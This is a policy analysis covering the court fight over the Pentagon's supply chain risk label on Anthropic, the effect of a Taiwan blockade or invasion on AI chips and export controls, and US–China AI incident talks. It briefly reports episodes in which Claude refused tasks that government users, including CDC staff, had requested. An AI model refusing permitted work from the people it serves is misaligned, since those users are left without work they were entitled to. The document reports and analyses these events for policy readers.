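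The same panel upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the act covers. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and there had been a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. These events left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

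The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision. The act allows the secretary to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

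Judge Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same episodes and reached the opposite conclusion. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over an operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, questioned Claude's use in it. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. He gave that assurance before the government acted on 27 February, so the operation can't have been the Iran war.

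Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority's reading is defensible because restrictions built into a model affect how it operates, and "any person" is a broad phrase. A narrower reading is also possible because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and probably means something similar. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats.

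### How both rulings can stand

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
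| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic needed a hearing first | Yes |
| Result | Struck down one label, the ban across agencies and the boycott | Upheld the other label |

The labels under the two statutes are independent, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the 2018 act even though Lin struck down the first label. Outside the Pentagon, her ruling stops most of the agencies that Anthropic sued from carrying out Trump's ban and lets military contractors buy Claude for their civilian business.

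The different statutes do not explain the whole disagreement. Whether the government punished speech and whether it gave fair notice are constitutional questions about almost the same events, and neither court has to follow the other in answering them. The findings are hard to reconcile by treating the angry posts and the boycott as punishment and the formal exclusion as a contract decision, because Lin found that the formal decision under section 3252 was retaliatory too. Hegseth signed that decision on the same day he made his decision under the 2018 act.

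Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, partly because of this conflict. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

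### May a supplier set limits on a military?

The government's best argument is about accountability for war, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

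Suppose dozens of armed boats are closing on an American destroyer, and its captain wants software to choose targets and fire without a person approving each shot. The captain would have seconds to decide whether a contract written in peacetime allows this. Michael testified that Anthropic had raised the possibility of exceptions in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for permission. The captain would not have time for that call. Even if Anthropic always said yes, officers might avoid relying on a tool that could become unavailable when they most needed it.

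Anthropic's best argument starts from its knowledge of Claude, which it had tested and judged unfit for these uses. A manufacturer may ordinarily refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic could not veto the war by refusing, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. The promise to stick to "lawful" uses also offers less protection than it seems to if the law on surveillance predates the technology. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government can answer that this proves it was defending a principle, but it also suggests that the limits would have restricted the military little.

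Punishing one company also affects others. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's measures would discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI. Trade associations for government contractors reported that their members feared the same treatment. If companies keep quiet about what their models can't safely do, the military loses information it needs.

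The two sides' arguments conflict less than their rhetoric suggests. The government's case is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but not for the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude or for a firm that caters for army bases to cancel its subscription. Anthropic has a strong claim to refuse a sale, but no right to remain a military supplier on terms the military rejects. The difficult cases involve subcontractors, because a defence company might build Claude deep into a larger system and the Pentagon would then depend on terms it had never negotiated. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with this, but the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth use a much stronger power.

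### Did the commitment hold?

Anthropic kept its two limits through an ultimatum, a presidential order and the start of a war. The government's response counts as an override because it punished the company for keeping a commitment. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the case doesn't show whether a company could keep such limits under a direct legal order.

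Anthropic's limits restrict what a customer does with a model, however capable the model is, whereas a frontier safety framework mainly ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A company can delay an unreleased model without any customer's agreement, but it can restrict use only if the customer accepts the terms and obeys them. In this respect Anthropic was defending an unusually vulnerable commitment. But the Pentagon wanted only looser terms on a model it already had. In a worse war it might want an unreleased model early or with its safety filters removed, which would mean asking the company to break the framework itself.

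The dispute began the autumn before the war, so the war did not cause it. The war mattered more later, when the D.C. Circuit cited the fighting as a reason not to interfere. A company that plans to rely on the courts should therefore expect less help from them in wartime, at least at first.

The financial cost of Anthropic's refusal is hard to estimate. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it to express doubts, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave these figures in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the damage. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had risen since. Lin gave this little weight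 because the growth came after she had suspended the measures.

The September ruling has probably raised the cost to Anthropic again. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. The label formally covers only defence work, but a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to keep separate software for that work.

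Anthropic could bear these costs better than most companies because it had a large commercial business and a model that the government badly wanted. In April, while one of the labels was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. A start-up that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have had no such leverage and might have run out of money in the month before Lin's first order.

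### The terms other companies accepted

Anthropic's limits have little effect on the military if it uses other companies' models instead. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was a competitor writing on the day Trump banned his company, so his description is weak evidence of what the terms allow. Hegseth's claim that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns is not neutral either, since he was using it to pressure Amodei.

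The Pentagon's current requirements are better documented than its suppliers' responses to them. Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services, so a company that wants the military's business has to accept "any lawful use" or negotiate an exception. If Hegseth was right about the other suppliers, most had agreed before he punished Anthropic, and the punishment did not change their terms. Some of their employees disagreed with that choice, and staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

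Any deterrent effect would appear later and be hard to observe, because a company that decides not to ask for a limit leaves no record of the decision. Anthropic warns in its petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Before 2026, a company that turned down a Pentagon contract term could expect to lose the contract. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, such a company now also risks losing customers that are defence contractors.

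## A blockade or invasion of Taiwan and the control of AI chips

Unlike the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude, a conflict over Taiwan could stop most of the factories that make AI chips. Chip controls and company safety frameworks both took shape while new chips arrived every quarter, so a halt would strain both. A stoppage of a few months would affect them very differently from one of several years.

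### Two scenarios

In the blockade scenario, China orders every ship bound for Taiwan to stop at a Chinese port for inspection, and for six months almost nothing gets through. The chip factories, or fabs, are undamaged. In the invasion scenario, Chinese troops land, and bombing, sabotage or the flight of engineers shuts the fabs for several years.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run war games on both a blockade and an invasion of Taiwan, in which teams play the governments and fixed rules determine the result of each move. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 blockade games set in 2028. In 21 of them, the organisers fixed how far each side would go, from coastguards boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked. For each week of game time, the organisers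 worked out how many ships had reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could still generate.

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, and in every war-game scenario its natural gas ran out in about ten days. Without new deliveries, its coal would last seven weeks and its oil 20 weeks. If nothing got through, electricity would fall to 20% of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) notes that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level.

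Power and materials would limit chip supplies more than the difficulty of getting chips off the island. Smugglers' light aircraft carry only about 500 pounds each, which Cancian considers too little to feed Taiwan. One flight could in principle carry tens of thousands of the largest AI processors, though, because a silicon wafer weighs about 125 grams and holds roughly 60 of them. Fuel for Taiwan's power stations, however, has to come by ship.

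When Taiwan had no American help in the war games, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of the ships bound for the island. In one game with American convoys, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal and then recovered within 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Two of the five free-play games ended with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. A long blockade is therefore unstable, since both sides would have strong reasons to end it or widen it.

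*The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports on 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Teams commanded the Chinese, Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces in turns of three and a half simulated days, and most games covered three or four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. China usually failed to take the island, but the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy and cost American and allied forces tens of thousands of troops, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. The games ended too early to show when Taiwan's chip fabs might reopen, but Cancian notes that building comparable ones elsewhere could take a decade.

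Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). It estimates that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3% of world output, a loss that Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares to the downturns of 2008–09 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Other estimates vary widely. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the minimum cost of a year-long blockade without lethal force at about 2%. Bloomberg's economists assume that industries cut production in step with their supply of chips. They calculate that a war would cost more than 15% if every industry that uses chips stopped completely. They also expect a real blockade to last much less than a year.

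### What Taiwan supplies

Companies in Taiwan handle three stages of making an AI system. TSMC etches the circuits onto wafers, packaging plants join each processor to stacks of fast memory, and other companies assemble the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system, Helios, depends on Taiwanese packaging firms such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and server makers such as Wistron. TSMC also makes OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño.

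Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 62%, while Cancian puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at more than 90%, counting a narrower class that is mainly 3-nanometre chips. The higher figure is probably more accurate for AI, because much of the remaining capacity belongs to Intel and Samsung, which make few of the processors used to train models.

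The best substitute for TSMC's plants in Taiwan is its site in Arizona, which began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024. TSMC has said the site will eventually hold about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. In 2025, however, AI processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor did not expect its Arizona plant to start production until 2028. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new plants will make a difference soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

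South Korea makes most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Samsung could make processors too. But engineers would have to redo much of the layout of a chip designed for TSMC, and test it again, before Samsung could make it. Japan supplies essential chemicals and machines, but its most advanced chipmaker, Rapidus, planned to begin mass production only in 2027. Both countries would also be close to the fighting. In Bloomberg's war scenario, South Korea loses 23% of its economic output and Japan 14.7%. Packaging would probably limit how many finished AI chips the two countries could produce in the first year without Taiwan, but the number is uncertain.

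The war with Iran tested another part of the supply chain by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off oil, gas and industrial chemicals from the Gulf, according to Chatham House. Qatar, which ships through the strait, normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Qatar also sells Taiwan natural gas for its power stations. Both are hard to stockpile. Liquid helium boils off within weeks, and Taiwan stores only about ten days' worth of gas.

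Chip sales nevertheless kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found no statistically significant slowdown in data through mid-2026. Sales lag production by some months, so these figures may miss part of the effect. Chipmakers could presumably draw on stockpiles and buy helium and gas from other countries, such as the United States. A blockade of Taiwan would stop shipments from every country, so the fact that the industry coped without Gulf supplies is weak evidence that Taiwan's fabs could cope with a blockade.

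### How much computing power a halt would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed stock has grown at the same rate and is now 100 units, it was 40 a year ago, so 60% of it is less than a year old. At that rate, it would reach 250 in another year.

If production stops for that year, the stock stays at 100, or 40% of the expected level. If production halves, the stock grows by 75 units instead of 150 and reaches 175, or 70% of the expected level. For any yearly growth factor *g*, a one-year halt leaves 1/*g* of the expected stock, and a year at half production leaves (*g* + 1)/(2*g*).

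Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles about every nine months, so a nine-month stoppage would leave half as much as expected. A six-month blockade could easily cause a stoppage that long, because idle fabs might need months to restart. If growth then resumed at the old rate, the stock of computing power would stay nine months behind schedule until manufacturers expanded faster than planned.

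The example assumes that no new chips come from anywhere, including Arizona and China, and that owners install chips as soon as they buy them. Stored chips would soften the effect at first, but Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. The example also ignores chip failures. If 5% of chips failed during a one-year halt, the stock would end at 38% of the expected level instead of 40%. The largest assumption is that growth would otherwise have continued. After a three-year halt, the stock would be about 6% of the projected level, but a projection of nearly 16-fold growth over three years is not very reliable.

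Epoch's latest figures support using one growth rate for both sales and stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, close to the rate for sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew much faster.

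| Growth in a year | Stock under a year old | Left after a one-year halt | Left after a year at half production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (if growth slows) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales since 2024) | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 2.6-fold (latest total capacity) | 62% | 38% | 69% |
| 3.3-fold (earlier estimate) | 70% | 30% | 65% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity to run agents) | 78% | 22% | 61% |

The last row makes the biggest difference. Newer chips are much better than old ones at running agents, so raw computing power understates how far companies that rely on agents would fall behind their plans.

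Bloomberg's economists expect production of advanced electronics outside China to fall by 75% in a war. If AI chip production fell by the same share, the stock would reach 137.5 units after a year, or 55% of the level expected without a war. That figure may be too high, because AI chips depend on Taiwan more than most electronics do.

### What a shortage would do to chip controls

A blockade would leave few new chips to license. Export controls would stay in force, but the shortage would do more than the controls to keep chips from Chinese buyers. Sales of the H200 to China would probably stop first, under the supply conditions in the January 2026 rule.

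Enforcement would get harder. Officials could no longer concentrate on a few exporters and would have to watch millions of chips in data centres around the world. Suppose the owner of 1,000 chips in Malaysia can resell them lawfully for $30,000 each or to a smuggler for $40,000, a difference of $10 million in total. In a shortage, the lawful price might rise to $80,000 and the smuggler's to $110,000. The owner would then gain an extra $30 million by selling to the smuggler, while the penalties and the number of inspectors stayed the same.

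The November 2026 rule on rented computing would be much weaker during a long halt in chip supplies. Its main threat against a data centre that serves Chinese developers without a licence is to cut off future chips, and few would be available anyway. Washington would need another threat, such as financial sanctions or the import restrictions it has already mentioned.

If a blockade or invasion halted the supply of new AI chips, which country led in AI would depend on the chips each already had. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A halt would preserve that advantage of roughly seven to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports a smaller gap, 14.3 million chips against 4.6 million at the end of 2025, because it counts chips regardless of their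 computing power.

A country's total computing power may matter less than how many chips one laboratory can gather in one place. CSIS argues that China could probably already build clusters to match the largest American ones of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model needed millions. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would delay the point at which models need that many. China would then be far behind in total computing power but perhaps close enough to train one very strong model.

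China's own fabs would also supply a larger share of the world's new AI computing power, even if they produced less. Suppose their share is 5% beforehand. If their output fell by 30% and everyone else's by 75%, it would rise to about 13%. They would get no new foreign machines, spare parts or Korean memory, so their share could shrink again as their stocks ran down.

The controls would face a different problem if China gained the fabs intact. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine Chinese exercises that scare off shipping until TSMC's share price collapses, after which a Chinese fund offers to buy 51% of the company in return for safe passage. They argue that Beijing could then overwhelm American controls by using chip supplies to reward or punish whole countries. But the fabs would still need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and their engineers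 might work badly or refuse to work. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, cites reports that ASML can disable its machines remotely. He also describes a proposal in a US Army journal to bomb the fabs in an invasion, which would keep them from China but make the shortage last for years.

Governments might meanwhile ration computing power at home. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand was outrunning supply even without a blockade. Rationing would be easy to organise in the United States, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Congress had kept the Defense Production Act in force, the president could use it to give the Pentagon's orders priority or allocate capacity directly. Controls that began as limits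 on China would then extend to American companies, and foreign customers of American data centres would probably be served last.

### Less testing, more secrecy

Safety tests and the systems that monitor a model after release both use computing power, and developers have planned for rapid growth in both. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If a developer expected four times as much computing power next year and got none of the increase, its managers could cut test runs to satisfy paying customers without changing the safety framework. Outsiders might notice only when the next risk report came out, if at all.

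The shortage would also give testers more time for each model, because a developer that can't train its next model on schedule has fewer new ones to test. In a short blockade, testing could be no worse than before, provided managers let the testers keep their share of the chips.

Rationing chips would give the government a new way to pressure developers over their frameworks. In February 2026 the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's contracts and customers, but not its supply of computing power. An official who allocates scarce chips could move an uncooperative developer down the list without ordering it to remove any safeguard. The developer would then have to weigh keeping its framework against being able to train models at all. This would override the framework in practice, and a court would find it harder to identify than pressure applied through an angry post by a cabinet secretary.

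Secrecy would weaken the promises that depend on knowing what competitors are doing. CSIS suggests that China may hide large clusters in places such as aluminium smelters, whose normal electricity use would disguise them, and that the United States may learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. Anthropic would find it even harder to meet the evidence requirements in its promises to delay. American developers doing military work would also publish less.

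### Would a halt slow dangerous AI?

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could slow AI development by cutting off the supply of new chips. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and no developer could keep that up for long without new chips. Better methods would also arrive more slowly, because researchers need chips to test ideas. A laboratory in the lead would have less reason to fear that a rival was about to overtake it with a huge new data centre. Legislators and safety researchers could use the extra months, which no international agreement has yet given them.

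However, the chips that already exist would allow far larger training runs than any in Epoch's figures. The largest of those runs, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, the site could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks and finish one ten times larger in about seven months.

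Developers could also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore outbid other users and keep growing even if the total supply did not. A government at war could go further and assign several companies' chips to one secret project. Its officials would want results quickly, and anyone who asked for another month of testing would have to convince them that the delay would not help the enemy.

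The outcome depends mainly on whether a government pools the existing chips. In a six-month blockade without fighting between the United States and China, a government probably wouldn't pool them, and frontier development would slow modestly because everyone would pay more for computing. In a long war, a government would have a reason to pool the chips and would be able to, since it would have only five large owners to deal with. Most of the industry could then slow down while the most dangerous project sped up.

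### Do the chips deter a war?

Many people describe Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield" that protects the island because both great powers would lose too much from a war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China's output would fall by 8.9% in a blockade and 11% in a war. The Lowy Institute argues that as other countries depend more on Taiwan for AI, they have more reason to defend the island, which makes coercion riskier.

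Pham and Scholten (2026) think this view gets the mechanism wrong. In *The Chain of Peace*, they argue that chips deter an invasion because no country can make the best ones alone. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to seize it, but the captured factories would soon stop working without Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. By contrast, a conqueror can use captured oil or farmland, and large volumes of trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

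The political scientist Dale Copeland has a rival theory, under which the controls themselves may be dangerous. He argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a dependent country may attack when it expects to lose access. Japan is the usual example. After the United States cut off its oil in 1941, Japan went to war within months and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. By this reasoning, American controls have weakened the shield since October 2022, because a halt in chip production would hurt China less if it cannot buy the chips anyway.

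Pham and Scholten answer that China could not gain chips by conquest as Japan gained oil. That is a good reply to the fear that China would invade to capture the fabs, but it doesn't address the worry that China might stop production there to hurt the United States, which receives about seven times as much AI computing power as China does. Tighter controls make that damage more one-sided.

The available evidence suggests that chips are a secondary consideration for Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that China's claim to Taiwan long predates the AI race, and that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries. A government planning to capture TSMC for its own industry would be unlikely to do this. But the ban would also make China less dependent on Taiwan, so a war would do it less harm. Lonnie Henley, a former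 American intelligence officer whom Cancian quotes, expects China to attack only if it decides that peaceful unification has become impossible, which would depend on politics in Taipei and Washington.

Nobody can prove that the shield has worked. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complained at the CSIS launch that officials credit deterrence whenever a war doesn't happen, with little research into why. Chip controls probably slightly reduce what Beijing would lose by attacking, without giving it a sufficient reason to attack. Moving production to Arizona involves a similar trade-off, since it would protect American AI companies from a blockade but give Washington one less reason to break it.

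## US–China AI talks in a Taiwan crisis

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They would need it most in a conflict over Taiwan, because a malfunctioning AI system could look like an attack. But China has repeatedly broken off official talks with the United States in disputes over Taiwan, and neither government has published how the channel would work.

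### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

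On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and by 26 September both governments had published the results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both texts commit the two countries to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

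Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, which is one leader's proposal and not a joint commitment.

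| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control" |

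Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably doesn't change what the channel covers, but it shows that the two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed.

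Only the September commitments appear in texts from both sides. The military understanding rests on Bessent's account. He was well placed to know, having just returned from the meeting, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

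Bessent also described the understanding in several ways, which would allow different uses of AI. Suppose a Chinese officer approves a drone attack on an American convoy, and software then chooses which ships to hit. If humans must take part in "any military decisions", the software is not allowed to choose alone. If the limit applies only to autonomy in major military actions, whether the software can choose alone depends largely on whether picking a target counts as a major action. Later in the interview Bessent said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", and the officer's approval would satisfy that.

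In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached an earlier understanding in Lima that was narrower but firmer, affirming that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, that single statement took more than a year to negotiate. The two governments have had much less time to agree on what Bessent described, which covers far more weapons.

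### Who would answer, and about what?

Public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also found it unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

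Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a staffing mismatch at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed.

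If the Treasury runs the new channel, a blockade would create a different problem. The Treasury would be drawing up financial sanctions against China, so Bessent's staff might have to ask Chinese officials to trust a technical warning on the same day they freeze Chinese banks' assets.

### When China stopped talking

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later China cancelled talks between senior commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several other matters. Climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, but the leaders did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023.

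The next refusal came during an actual incident. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, but China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The United States had also withheld talks as a penalty, postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing the day before the shooting.

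In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of US arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held only one round, in November 2023. China used the talks as leverage in a dispute that had no direct connection with their subject.

### When rivals kept talking

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because some messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter line, not a telephone, and operators tested it every hour. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was the first leader to use it in a crisis, on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The two governments exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

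The hotline made both governments' intentions clearer but did not make them friendlier. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate, which Soviet forces in the area could check by watching where the aircraft went. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria.

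Both sides used the hotline again in the Middle East war of October 1973. But the most alarming Soviet message of that war, a threat to send troops unilaterally, went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. A government with a hotline may therefore still send its most serious messages another way.

Missile launch notifications have lasted even longer. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date and the launch and impact areas. Russia kept sending these notices after it suspended New START in February 2023. The next month, a deputy foreign minister appeared to announce that all notifications would end, but he soon clarified that launch notices would continue.

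### A favour or a protection

A government that tests a missile without warning risks a nuclear response. The warning protects the sender at least as much as the receiver, so withholding it would be a poor way to punish the other side. Arms control talks are easier to withdraw from. If the other side wants the meeting more, a government can cancel it to show displeasure with little harm to itself and without using force or tariffs.

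China has refused some communication with the United States and accepted other communication. In September 2024, two months after suspending arms control talks, it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. His counterpart took both calls. So the refusals of 2022 to 2024 do not prove that China would refuse every call in a war.

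China has a coherent argument for refusing a reliable crisis line. American ships and aircraft patrol close to its coast, and such a line makes those patrols safer for the United States. Chinese officers have compared this to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. If Washington can't count on someone answering, it may keep its forces further away. But this threat only works if accidents really are harder to control, and China would suffer from them too.

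The stakes may also explain some of the contrast. Nobody expected Pelosi's flight to start a nuclear war, whereas the wars of 1967 and 1973 could have drawn in both superpowers. If the stakes do matter, a blockade would give Beijing a stronger reason to keep a line open than any of the disputes since 2022 did. The balloon incident counts against this, because China refused a call just after an encounter between the two militaries that needed explaining. But by then the balloon was down and the danger had largely passed.

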